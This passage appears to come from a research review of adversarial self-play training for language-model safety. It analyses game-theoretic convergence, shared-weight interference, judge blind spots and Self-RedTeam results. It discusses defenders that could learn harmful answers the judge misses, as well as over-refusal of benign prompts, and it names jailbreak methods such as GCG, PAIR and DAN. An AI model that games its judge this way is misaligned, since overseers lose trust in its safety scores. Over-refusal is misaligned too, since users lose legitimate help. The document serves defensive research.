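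One test used artificial data with one robust feature, which was right 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training produced a classifier that was right on every unaltered example but had 0% accuracy under attack. Solving for the equilibrium directly gave 70% accuracy on both unaltered and attacked examples. On images of handwritten zeros and ones, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for the direct solution.

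The proof assumes that each player finds an exact best response in every round. This is closer to the staged loop of attack and repair than to self-play, where both players take small steps. In the test on digits, the two methods were about equally robust when the defender took one small step per round, but alternating training lost almost 20 points when the defender took three.

Small steps do not ensure convergence either. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules in which players favour whatever has worked best so far, while a regularisation term stops them from committing too fast. It proves that in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all the options, two such players keep returning close to where they started, even if their steps are infinitely small. Only their average play over time approaches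 the equilibrium. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) reports that with steps of a fixed size, play moves away from such an equilibrium, while the average still comes close to it.

The earlier game with two attacks shows how averaging makes the defender less exploitable. At equilibrium, attacks succeed 35% of the time. An attacker who knows that the defender is currently using defence 1 succeeds 60% of the time. This gain of 25 points over the equilibrium value is the defender's exploitability. For defence 2, it is 15 points. If the defender picked between the two at random with equal probability, the better attack would succeed 40% of the time, so the defender's exploitability would be only 5 points.

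To get this benefit with language models, a developer would have to keep many past versions and pick one at random for each conversation. Averaging the versions' weights would not be equivalent, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. Developers normally release a single version, which the averaging theorems do not cover.

With Self-RedTeam's practical rewards, refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones is best whatever the attacker sends, so a defender that could set its response to each prompt separately would gain nothing by cycling. But a neural network uses the same features to respond to many prompts, which makes it more like the classifier that Balcan and colleagues studied. Role play could act as a non-robust feature, since an attacker can add it to benign requests or leave it out of harmful ones. Claude v1.3's refusal of harmless role play suggests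 that it relied on this feature to some extent.

### Convergence to a slightly different game

Regularisation towards a fixed reference strategy can stop the cycling. *The Harder Path* (2026) describes a zero-sum game in which each player's objective includes a KL penalty of weight τ. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, and a larger τ allows faster convergence to it. But that equilibrium's exploitability in the original game can grow in proportion to τ.

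Suppose that in the game with two attacks the penalty pulls both players towards using their options equally often. At τ = 0.1, the defender's probability of using defence 1 moves from 0.375 to 0.40, and the better attack succeeds 36% of the time instead of 35%. At τ = 1 it succeeds almost 40% of the time. These increases are small because the reference strategy is reasonable. They can be much larger when the reference model almost always answers a harmful prompt, as the KL calculation in the previous section showed.

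Some methods can recover the original equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) compares Regularised Nash Dynamics, which periodically resets the reference to the current strategy, with Magnetic Mirror Descent, which keeps it fixed. Regularised Nash Dynamics provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while the exploitability of Magnetic Mirror Descent stays above zero. *NashPG* (Yu and Liu, 2025) also regularises in several rounds and proves that each round brings the players closer to an equilibrium. Gradually reducing the penalty works too, as *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes, at least for strategies in the explicit forms that the proofs cover.

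In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use the initial checkpoint as the reference throughout training, so even perfect convergence would lead to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Resetting the reference would remove the bias towards the starting model's unsafe answers, but it would also do less to preserve the model's fluency and general abilities.

### One network in both roles

Self-RedTeam trains a single network to attack and defend, with different instructions for each role. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the roles interfere with each other. They base this argument on the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises a reward fastest.

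Let π(x) be the probability that the network writes prompt x as the attacker, π(y | x) the probability that it gives response y as the defender, and r the defender's score. The defender's average reward is J = E[r], and the attacker's is −J. The probability of a whole exchange is π(x)π(y | x). A standard identity in reinforcement learning then gives

∇J = E[r(∇log π(x) + ∇log π(y | x))].

The attacker's full gradient is exactly the opposite, so adding the two would give zero and the network would learn nothing. In practice, training credits each role only for the words it wrote. The defender's update is D = E[r∇log π(y | x)] and the attacker's is A = −E[r∇log π(x)]. Their sum is the expression that La Malfa and colleagues analyse:

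A + D = E[r(∇log π(y | x) − ∇log π(x))].

When the defender resists an attack, r is positive, so the update makes the safe response more likely and the attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, r is negative, so the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful response less likely. La Malfa and colleagues claim that these changes conflict because they are made to the same weights. The network then settles in a "stagnant middle ground", where it avoids prompts it already handles and does not discover stronger attacks.

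The signs alone do not establish this. An attacker with its own weights would also drop attacks that fail and repeat those that work. Interference depends on whether an update meant for one role changes how the network plays the other. If the network takes a small step of size η in the direction A + D, its defence against a fixed set of attacks improves by approximately

η(‖D‖² + A·D).

With separate networks, only the first term, ‖D‖², would be present. Sharing weights adds the second term, A·D, which is positive and helps the defender when the two updates point in similar directions, but is negative and harms it when they oppose each other. If A·D is below −‖D‖², the step makes the defence worse.

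La Malfa and colleagues do not determine the sign of A·D. They make a similar calculation with the full gradients of the two rewards, but those are exact opposites in any zero-sum game, so their product is negative whether or not the roles interfere. A·D is plausibly negative in some cases, because a network that learns to refuse harmful requests may also become less likely to write attacks. Paulus and colleagues had to use a version of Llama with its refusals removed as the attacker, because the ordinary model would not produce attacks. They also argue that a network that can be prompted to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender.

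Shared weights also undermine a step in the Self-RedTeam proof. The proof assumes the attacker can switch to a prompt that breaks the defender while the defender stays the same. A single network playing both roles might not be able to learn to send that prompt without changing its own response to it. Training could then stop at a point where no small change to the weights helps, even though a separate attacker would still find a prompt that breaks the defender. La Malfa and colleagues propose giving each role its own small set of trainable weights on top of a frozen network, which removes the interference term.

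Liu and colleagues also found it critical to normalise the training signal separately for each role when one network learns both. They subtract the role's average signal and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the defender wins 90% of the time. If the two roles were normalised together, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 1, so the signals would not change. The update would then make 90% of the attacker's prompts less likely and 90% of the defender's responses more likely, all with equal force. With separate normalisation, a successful attack gets a signal of +3 and a failed one gets −0.33, so the rare success stands out. The defender gets −3 for a loss and +0.33 for a win.

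Normalising each role's rewards separately keeps the more successful role from dominating and strengthens the signal from rare events, but it doesn't stop the two roles' updates from interfering with each other. Subtracting a constant from a role's rewards leaves its average gradient unchanged, and dividing them by a positive number changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Updates that opposed each other before normalisation therefore still do afterwards.

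### What a limited attacker leaves uncovered

A trained attacker can only learn from prompts it happens to write. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seed prompts, gave half of them to the attacker and processed each one once, so the attacker wrote at most about 13,000 prompts in a run. If each attempt had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a particular kind of successful prompt, there would be an 88% chance that the attacker never wrote one, in which case training would have no success of that kind to reinforce.

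Other limits are deliberate. The KL penalty and the requirement to keep the seed's intent make training more stable and attacks more realistic, but they also narrow the range of prompts the guarantee covers.

A simple bound shows how much protection is left. Let f(x) be the probability that the trained defender fails on prompt x. Suppose the failure rate at equilibrium is v, and no attacker that the training method could produce raises it above v + e. Now take a test whose prompts follow a distribution T, and let S be the distribution of prompts from the trainable attacker closest to it. Let d be the total variation distance between T and S, the measure introduced earlier for comparing two attackers. The difference between the two failure rates is

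Σ f(x)[T(x) − S(x)],

with the sum taken over all prompts. Prompts that are more common under S contribute nothing positive, so leaving them out can only raise the total. For the rest, f(x) is at most 1, so the total is at most the sum of T(x) − S(x) over prompts that are more common under T, which is d. The failure rate on the test is therefore at most

v + e + d.

With v = 0 and e = 0.02, a distance of 0.1 gives a limit of 12%. A distance of 0.9 gives 92%, which is almost no guarantee.

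If the attacker can send anything, some attacker matches the test exactly, so the distance d is zero and the bound depends only on how close training came to equilibrium. If the test uses an attack method that no trainable attacker would produce, d is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. We cannot tighten the bound without knowing more about the defender, because in the worst case the test replaces prompts that the defender always handles with prompts on which it always fails, which raises the failure rate by d.

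Total variation distance is also a harsh measure for text, because it treats two prompts as unrelated unless they match word for word. Putting every prompt into the past tense could bring d close to 1. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes sensitivity to such rewording as a real weakness of trained models, which may resist a complex, optimised attack and then comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language.

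Hu and colleagues divide the error into two parts that correspond roughly to d and e. The first is how poorly the training data cover the real range of prompts, and the second is how far the search falls short of the worst attack near each prompt. They think adversarial training has concentrated on improving the search and neglected coverage. They propose generating training prompts with a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful response to prompts that might have led to it. They proved that if the loss lies between −M and M, and the generated prompts are within an average distance ε of the real ones, then the risks on the two sets of prompts differ by at most 2Mε.

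The theorem gives developers a reason to improve the generator, but nobody can measure ε directly because the real distribution is unknown. Both bounds also describe average failure on a fixed set of prompts. Someone who studies a particular defender can choose the prompts it handles worst, which may be rare in any natural distribution.

Learning theory has a similar gap. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) shows that access to an imperfect attack algorithm during training ensures robustness to future attacks from that algorithm. It leaves open whether such a guarantee can cover a whole family of attack algorithms.

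### Harm that the judge misses

A defender at equilibrium gives responses that the judge classifies as safe. Training does not penalize harmful responses that the judge misses, so it may leave them in place or even make them more common.

Suppose the starting model responds to a harmful prompt with a refusal 10% of the time, a plainly harmful answer 80% of the time, and a less obvious harmful answer 10% of the time. The judge scores the plainly harmful answer −1, but it mistakes the less obvious one for a safe answer and scores it 0, the same as a refusal. It therefore catches eight in nine harmful answers. Training with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 almost eliminates the plainly harmful answer. The other two responses have equal scores, so they keep their original one-to-one ratio, and each now appears about half the time. The true attack success rate is then about 50%, although it is almost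 zero when measured by the judge's scores.

The attacker doesn't expose harmful answers that the judge misses, because it gets no reward for eliciting them. If the judge also gave points for usefulness, such an answer might score higher than a refusal, and the defender would learn to prefer it. Self-RedTeam's extra reward for correct refusals offers some protection, but only when the judge recognises that the prompt is harmful.

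Judge error adds another term to the bound. Let m be the share of test exchanges in which the response is harmful and the judge calls it safe. The true failure rate is at most v + e + d + m. If m is 3%, the 12% limit from the earlier example becomes 15%. But m may be larger on unfamiliar prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was far less accurate on new prompts in Young's tests, and Liu and colleagues used a Qwen3Guard model as a judge in some of their training runs.

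Paulus and colleagues think judges that score one response at a time are especially easy to exploit, because their scores are inconsistent across contexts and there is no ground truth to check them against. AdvGame's pairwise comparisons remove the need for a consistent scale, but if both responses are harmful in a way the judge cannot detect, its choice gives the defender no training signal about safety.

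### When the attacker maximises the wrong score

A zero-sum game can lose its guarantee even when every label is correct, if the players optimise a substitute for the outcome that matters. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) showed this for classifiers. In the ideal game, the attacker tries to cause errors. Because an error either happens or doesn't, it gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so researchers usually replace the error with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class.

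The surrogate loss is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can reduce the error by lowering the loss. But the loss is a poor objective for the attacker, who can raise it without causing any errors.

Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two changes to an image:

| | Probability of correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Result |
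|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| Change 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Error |

An attacker who maximises the loss picks change 1 and misses the error that change 2 would have caused. The defender then trains on an example it already classifies correctly. Even if both players optimise perfectly, the defender may remain vulnerable to change 2.

Robey and colleagues solve this by giving the players different objectives. The attacker maximises the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one, which is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. The defender still minimises the smooth loss. The game is no longer zero-sum, but the attacker now finds an error whenever one exists, provided it can find the maximum margin. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method was about as robust as standard adversarial training. It also avoided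 robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images falls as training continues.

The objection applies to some training methods more than others. Self-RedTeam's judge gives yes-or-no labels, and reinforcement learning doesn't need a smooth reward, so the attacker can be trained directly to cause what the judge labels a failure. Methods that search for attacks by gradient usually maximise the probability of a chosen harmful reply instead. An attack can raise that probability a lot without making the model produce the reply, and the search ignores any other harmful reply an attack may cause. Paulus and colleagues' complaint about gibberish is related, because a defender facing such an attacker practises staying coherent when it needs to practise resisting harmful requests.

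### When theory does predict transfer

The distance bound makes no assumption about how a defender's behaviour on one prompt relates to its behaviour on another. A theory that predicts transfer between prompts needs such an assumption. For image classifiers, *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) bounds performance against new attacks in terms of how much the model's features vary across the attacks used in training.

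A more specific prediction for language models concerns attacks that append a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. Longer suffixes tend to be more effective, but they take a lot of compute to generate during training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on short suffixes is enough to defend against long ones. According to their theory, the training length only has to grow with the square root of the attack length, so if attackers make their suffixes four times as long, the developer needs to double the length used in training.

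They proved this for a much simpler system, a transformer with a single linear attention layer. It sees N solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker adds M more examples and can alter each of them by a limited amount. Training on attacks of length M_train and testing on attacks of length M_test gives an error of at most

O(D) + O(D²/N) + O(N² × M_test²/M_train⁴),

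where D is the number of dimensions in each example. Only the last term depends on the lengths of the attacks. The attacker's influence on the prediction grows with M_test, multiplied by the strength of the weights through which the altered examples act. Training against longer attacks shrinks those weights roughly in proportion to 1/M_train². The error is squared, which gives M_test²/M_train⁴. Multiplying M_test by 4 and M_train by 2 multiplies both the top and the bottom by 16, so the term stays the same.

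The proof also assumes that the attacks are not much longer than the original prompt, that the model starts from particular initial weights, and that it trains for an unlimited time on an upper bound on the real loss. The result describes scaling but does not give the number of tokens that would be enough for a real model. It also concerns longer versions of the same attack, one of the milder kinds of novelty.

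Within that range, experiments supported the prediction well. Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens from one attack method, GCG, and tested them on suffixes of up to 120 tokens. For GCG itself, the attack success rate rose with √M_test/M_train in every model, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate by at least 30% even for 120-token suffixes. The distance bound would have allowed a failure rate of 100% in that case, because no 20-token suffix is identical to a 120-token one, which makes the distance between the two sets of prompts 1.

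Transfer to other attack methods was less predictable. In most cases, two other suffix attacks, AmpleGCG and Zhu's AutoDAN, almost never worked after training. For BEAST and GCQ, the predicted relationship with length appeared in only some models. In Llama-3-8B the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for GCQ, although training still held the success rate to 50% or less. Fu and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several attack methods.

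Two other attacks in the experiments, DeepInception and PAIR, do not use suffixes. DeepInception succeeded against Vicuna-7B 76% of the time before training, but stopped working once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens. PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, saw its success rate fall from 84% to between 42% and 55%, and longer training suffixes did not reduce it further. The theorem does not cover either attack, so it cannot explain why the same training stopped one completely and left the other working about half the time.

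## Experiments in which one model plays both sides

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five open models, and on most measures the trained models resisted attacks better than the originals. Almost any training on harmful prompts might do that, so the improvement alone is weak evidence that the game helped. Better evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method, in this case the attacker, to find out what it contributes.

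### How Self-RedTeam trains a model

Three of the models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The others were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a variant of it with its refusals removed. The 26,000 seed prompts were plain requests from WildJailbreak, a large synthetic collection. The benign half imitate the form of harmful requests without the bad intent. Each training step goes like this:

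1. The network plays the attacker and rewrites half of the prompts. It reasons privately first and then writes the new prompt. The other half go to the defender unchanged.
2. The same network plays the defender. It sees each prompt but not the attacker's reasoning, reasons privately itself, and answers.
3. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
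4. Those three labels set the rewards for harm and refusal described earlier. The extra rewards for format and intent come on top.
5. The network learns from both roles at once, and the next step uses the new weights for both.

A run lasts about 200 steps and takes two to four hours on four high-end GPUs.

The reward for keeping the seed's intent has the side effect of discouraging the attacks that look most innocent. WildGuard judges intent from the rewritten prompt, so the attacker receives a penalty if it disguises a harmful request well enough that WildGuard classifies it as harmless.

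In the main version of the method, the model also trains during the game on 30,000 benign examples, with answers and reasoning that the original model wrote. This fine-tuning is meant to preserve the model's ability to hold a normal conversation.

### Self-play compared with static training

The ablation trains a defender with the same judge but no attacker, which Liu and colleagues call training on static attacks. For Qwen2.5-14B, with auxiliary fine-tuning in both cases, attacks succeeded at these rates:

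| Test | Original model | Static training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, adversarial prompts | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial prompts | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, adversarial prompts | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, a set of persona jailbreaks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench, plain harmful requests | 5.6% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Static training accounts for much of the improvement on every test. Self-play lowers attack success by a further 13 points on WildJailbreak and 2 points on HarmBench, but does not lower it further on DAN.

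Liu and colleagues report that self-play improved on static training by an average of 17.3%. This figure averages the relative changes on eleven measures, and more than half of it comes from the plain harmful prompts in WildGuardTest. The failure rate on those prompts fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. Without that measure, the average would be about 9%.

Results from the other four models help show which of these differences are reliable. The next table shows how many percentage points lower attack success was with self-play than with static training. A negative number means self-play did worse.

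| Model | WildJailbreak, with fine-tuning | HarmBench, with | DAN, with | WildJailbreak, without fine-tuning | HarmBench, without | DAN, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.6 | 1.5 | −0.2 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 27.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 24.2 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 | 20.5 | 3.0 | −4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals removed | 19.2 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 15.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

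Self-play does better on WildJailbreak in all ten comparisons. With auxiliary fine-tuning, it makes no consistent difference on HarmBench, and on DAN it helps only the Llama without refusals. Without the fine-tuning, it helps every model on HarmBench and all three Qwen models on DAN. Self-play therefore seems to give the defender some robustness that carries over to other attacks, but the fine-tuning removes most of it. The fine-tuning uses only benign examples answered by the original model, so it may push the defender back towards its old behaviour.

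Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. HarmBench has 1,500 adversarial prompts, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence of a real difference. Results also vary between training runs. Eight checkpoints of the Llama without refusals averaged 24.0% on WildJailbreak, plus or minus 8.1 points.

Self-play also made the models somewhat less likely to comply with benign prompts that were phrased to look harmful. With fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B failed to comply with 3.1% of these prompts after self-play and 1.2% after static training. For the Llama without refusals, the figures were 19.4% and 10.6%. Part of self-play's advantage may therefore come from the models refusing more prompts that resemble attacks, whether or not they are harmful.

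The larger problem with the ablation is that it changes two things at once, because self-play adds both disguised prompts and an opponent that learns. All 26,000 prompts come from the plain parts of WildJailbreak, so they would be disguised only if an attacker rewrote them. By Liu and colleagues' account of their data, the static defender never trained on a disguised request, while the self-play defender saw about 13,000 rewritten ones.

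Training a third defender on the same seeds, rewritten by a frozen attacker, could show whether the benefit comes from practising on disguised prompts or from the game itself. If this defender did as well as the self-play defender, the game would be unnecessary. The ablation doesn't include this test. It does include an attacker trained against a fixed defender, but that run produces no new defender to test.

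### How unfamiliar the tests were

Self-play has its largest advantage on WildJailbreak, which is also the test closest to training. Its adversarial prompts are based on plain requests from the same collection that supplied the seeds. Another system rewrote these requests using tactics collected from real users, so some of the disguises may be new to the defender, but the defender practised seeing through reworded requests during training. WildGuardTest is a separate set of prompts, but it comes from the same project as the judge.

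HarmBench and DAN are better tests of new attack methods. HarmBench's adversarial prompts include 100 from each of 15 methods, and the requests come from a different source. However, its creators had prepared these attacks against other models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna, so none exploits a weakness particular to the Self-RedTeam defenders. DAN prompts tell the model to adopt a persona with no rules, and people wrote them long before this experiment.

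The plain harmful requests from HarmBench, OR-Bench, XSTest and StrongREJECT come from different sources than the training prompts but use no attack. The original 14B model already responded safely to most of them, which leaves little room to compare the two kinds of training. On OR-Bench, for example, it responded safely to 89.3% of prompts, and the two trained versions did so for 97.7% and 98.5%.

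None of the tests isolates a new harm topic, because the seeds cover many topics and Liu and colleagues held none of them back. They also did not test models with tools. Their only change of setting was from single prompts to conversations, which they tested with an attack called X-Teaming.

X-Teaming is one of three attacks in the experiment that adapt to the model under test. It spreads an attempt over several turns of conversation, while PAIR and AutoDAN work on a single prompt. The three Qwen models, with auxiliary fine-tuning, gave these results:

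| Model | PAIR, before and after | AutoDAN, before and after | X-Teaming, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

PAIR became 39% to 51% less successful, which is good evidence that the trained models can resist an attack method that wasn't used in training. X-Teaming, which had ten attack plans for each of 50 harmful requests, still succeeded most of the time. It succeeded on four fewer requests against the 7B model and five fewer against the 14B model, and chance could explain either drop.

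Liu and colleagues did not run these attacks on the statically trained defenders in the main results or the appendix. For the same models, static training with auxiliary fine-tuning matched or nearly matched self-play on HarmBench and DAN, so it might have done as well as self-play against PAIR.

### A wider range of attacks

If self-play does protect against unfamiliar attacks, one likely reason is that the attacker has to keep changing its approach. Liu and colleagues compared attacks from a self-play attacker with attacks from one trained against a fixed defender. They took about 250 attacks from each and had GPT-4o label each attack with whichever of 35 known tactics was most prominent in it.

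The attacker that faced a fixed defender used a single tactic 86.3% of the time, while the self-play attacker's most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. The effective number of tactics summarises this spread. It is 2^H, where H is the entropy of an attacker's distribution of tactics, which is higher when attacks are spread more evenly. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would have an H of 2 and an effective number of 4. The effective number was 4.6 for the self-play attacker and 1.9 for the other attacker.

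This supports the complaint that an attacker facing a static model keeps finding the same few exploits. It is much weaker support for Jaques's expectation that self-play will eventually cover the whole space of attacks, because five of the 35 listed tactics made up 99% of the self-play attacker's sample. The list is also incomplete, and tactics that rely on a conversation or tools could not appear in the sample.

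Liu and colleagues also argue that the attacks were new to the model. The original model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a text, was 8.6 on its own attacks and 24.7 on the trained attacker's. Perplexity would be higher for unusual attacks, but also for clumsily written ones.

### Did the defender learn to fool the judge?

If the defender has learned to give harmful answers that WildGuard fails to detect, it will score well on any test that uses WildGuard to grade answers. Liu and colleagues give three responses to this objection.

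One experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard, but still used WildGuard for the tests. Eight of eleven measures improved compared with the model trained with WildGuard, and attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 48.9% to 44.1%. The scores should have worsened if the original gains came from exploiting WildGuard, so this is strong evidence against that explanation, though both classifiers could miss the same kinds of harm.

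Other judges scored the adaptive attacks. A HarmBench classifier scored PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o scored X-Teaming. These attacks also succeeded less often, although the X-Teaming results are too noisy to add much evidence.

The last reply is that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench use predefined labels instead of a guard model, and that Self-RedTeam improved results on all four. But those labels classify the prompts, so the evaluation procedure still cuts each answer to 512 tokens and uses a classifier to decide whether it is a refusal or harmful. The results are also not uniformly positive, since Llama 3.1's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

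### What the training costs

Llama 3.1 lost some general ability. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a strong reference model, its win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as those about format and length, its score fell from 77.3% to 69.3%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

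The Qwen models did better on AlpacaEval 2, and the 14B version improved from 36.9% to 38.1%. But its IFEval score fell from 80.4% to 74.3%. Static training lowered it almost as much, to 74.6%, so the game probably didn't cause the drop.

Much of the loss of ability comes from the reasoning format. Without auxiliary fine-tuning, self-play with private reasoning cut the 14B model's AlpacaEval win rate to 21.0%, while self-play without reasoning left it at 37.7%. Wen and colleagues found a similar loss in MAGIC when they made the defender use a reasoning format, so they require it only of the attacker.

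For Llama, however, private reasoning greatly reduces over-refusal. Without private reasoning or auxiliary fine-tuning, self-play cut attack success on WildJailbreak to 2.4%, but the model complied with only 52.8% of benign prompts that looked harmful. With reasoning, attack success was 14.0% and compliance was 85.2%.

### Does sharing a network weaken the attacker?

The earlier analysis of shared weights left open whether the two roles interfere in practice, and there is some evidence from Llama that they do. In a sample of 4,527 attempts, its attacker refused to write an attack 25% of the time. The rate was 7% for the Llama without refusals and about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. Liu and colleagues think that the ordinary Llama's strong tendency to refuse carries over into the attacker's role.

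With auxiliary fine-tuning, self-play's advantage on WildJailbreak was smallest for the ordinary Llama, at 4.5 points, and largest for the Llama without refusals, at 19.2 points. The Llama without refusals may have produced better training because it was more willing to write attacks. It also had far more room to improve, since attacks succeeded against it 99.1% of the time before training.

A second experiment suggests the opposite. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, trained single models as both attacker and defender with a method called Safety Self-Play. A judge scores each answer from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4 and the attacker's is (score − 1)/4, so the two add up to 1. The method also saves prompts that beat the defender and reuses them later, favouring those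 that are still hard or have had few repeats.

On Qwen2.5-7B, six attack methods succeeded between 39% and 95% of the time before training and between 1.3% and 3.0% afterwards. When Wang and colleagues used separate models for the two roles, the rates after training were higher, between 4.9% and 7.1%. The same change also raised the rates on three other models. These results conflict with La Malfa and colleagues' view that sharing weights weakens self-play, although the version with separate models may have needed different training settings.

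Removing the saved prompts also made the defender worse, with rates between 4.3% and 5.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. This fits the cycling theory, because the saved prompts keep earlier attacks in training.

These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar prompts than the low rates suggest. Wang and colleagues removed the test requests from the training data, but the training and test sets both drew partly on HarmBench. They also did not train a defender against a fixed attacker, so their results cannot show what the game added. Their rates are not comparable with those of Self-RedTeam, because PAIR succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-7B 80.4% of the time in their tests and 30.5% of the time in Liu and colleagues'.

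Safety Self-Play also trains only on harmful requests, so a defender could earn the maximum reward by refusing everything. The trained models refused 24% to 25% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, and four other defences refused more. Wang and colleagues give no rate for the original models, so it is unclear how much of this over-refusal the training caused.

### An independent re-test

La Malfa and colleagues tested the three Qwen versions of Self-RedTeam again, as a baseline for their own method. They found smaller improvements on two of the main tests:

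| Test and model | Liu and colleagues, before and after | La Malfa and colleagues, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 94.9% → 88.5% |
| WildJailbreak, 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 89.7% → 72.6% |
| WildJailbreak, 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 84.5% → 66.1% |
| DAN, 3B | 51.7% → 33.0% | 67.7% → 60.3% |
| DAN, 7B | 39.0% → 22.2% | 61.3% → 42.3% |
| DAN, 14B | 21.7% → 10.6% | 64.7% → 46.7% |
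| HarmBench, 3B | 26.5% → 17.8% | 24.1% → 15.6% |
| HarmBench, 7B | 27.8% → 16.1% | 23.4% → 15.6% |
| HarmBench, 14B | 13.1% → 6.4% | 11.9% → 5.6% |

The two sets of results agree closely on HarmBench. On WildJailbreak, the 7B and 14B models improved about half as much as Liu and colleagues found, and the 3B model improved about a fifth as much.

The original models also scored differently in the two papers, even though both teams used the same safety toolkit from the Allen Institute for AI. On StrongREJECT, the original 3B model responded safely 92.0% of the time in one paper and 49.7% in the other. Training cannot explain this difference, so the tests must have differed in their prompts, settings or scoring.

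One likely difference is the reasoning format. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning and answer together, then extracted the answer for scoring. La Malfa and colleagues used the toolkit's default prompts. A defender that has learned to reason before it answers may be less careful without an instruction to reason. If so, part of its protection depends on the instructions around the user's prompt. Neither team tested this, and it would not explain why the HarmBench results agree.

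The 3B model may also be atypical of the method, because it retained the format of the game so poorly. When La Malfa and colleagues ran it as an attacker with the training instructions, it produced reasoning for only 9% of its attacks, compared with 99% and 100% for the larger models. It often wrote instructions for improving a prompt instead of an attack. Using a different version of Self-RedTeam would not explain the 88.5% either, because every 3B version that Liu and colleagues trained, including those with no attacker, scored 68.1% or less.

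The papers' results on over-refusal also differ. Compliance with the benign prompts in XSTest rose slightly for all three models in the original tests and fell by 1.6 to 2.8 points in the re-test.

Running the same weights through both procedures could settle much of this. *SafeSelfPlay checkpoints*, a third-party release by xudongwu, contains a 200-step reproduction on Llama 3.1 and points to an official collection of the original weights. Until someone runs that comparison, the improvement on HarmBench is the best-supported result, and the size of the improvement on WildJailbreak is uncertain. The re-test includes no defender from static training, so it cannot show whether the game caused either improvement.

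### How far the defenders were from equilibrium

Neither Self-RedTeam experiment trained a best-responding attacker to measure exploitability, but the test results give a lower bound on it. With Self-RedTeam's rewards and correct labels, attacks at an exact equilibrium would never succeed. An attacker that only sent WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts would succeed against the trained 14B model 37.2% of the time. Because the model always gives its most likely answer in these tests, an attacker that could repeat one successful prompt would succeed every time.

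The trained defender is therefore not at an equilibrium of the game in the theorem, where the attacker can send anything. It could still be close to an equilibrium of the narrower game used in training. In terms of the earlier bound, the 37.2% could come from e, the defender's remaining weakness against attackers the method could produce, or from d, the distance between those attackers and the test. A developer could measure e by freezing the finished defender and training new attackers against it under the same rules.

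Liu and colleagues suggest that their defender reaches the safe region the theorem predicts, because its share of harmless answers settles near 100% during training. But that share measures success only against the current attacker, and a defender can win nearly every round because its opponent is weak. In the ablation, static training also reached nearly perfect harmlessness on its own prompts, but the 14B defender it produced failed on half of the WildJailbreak prompts.

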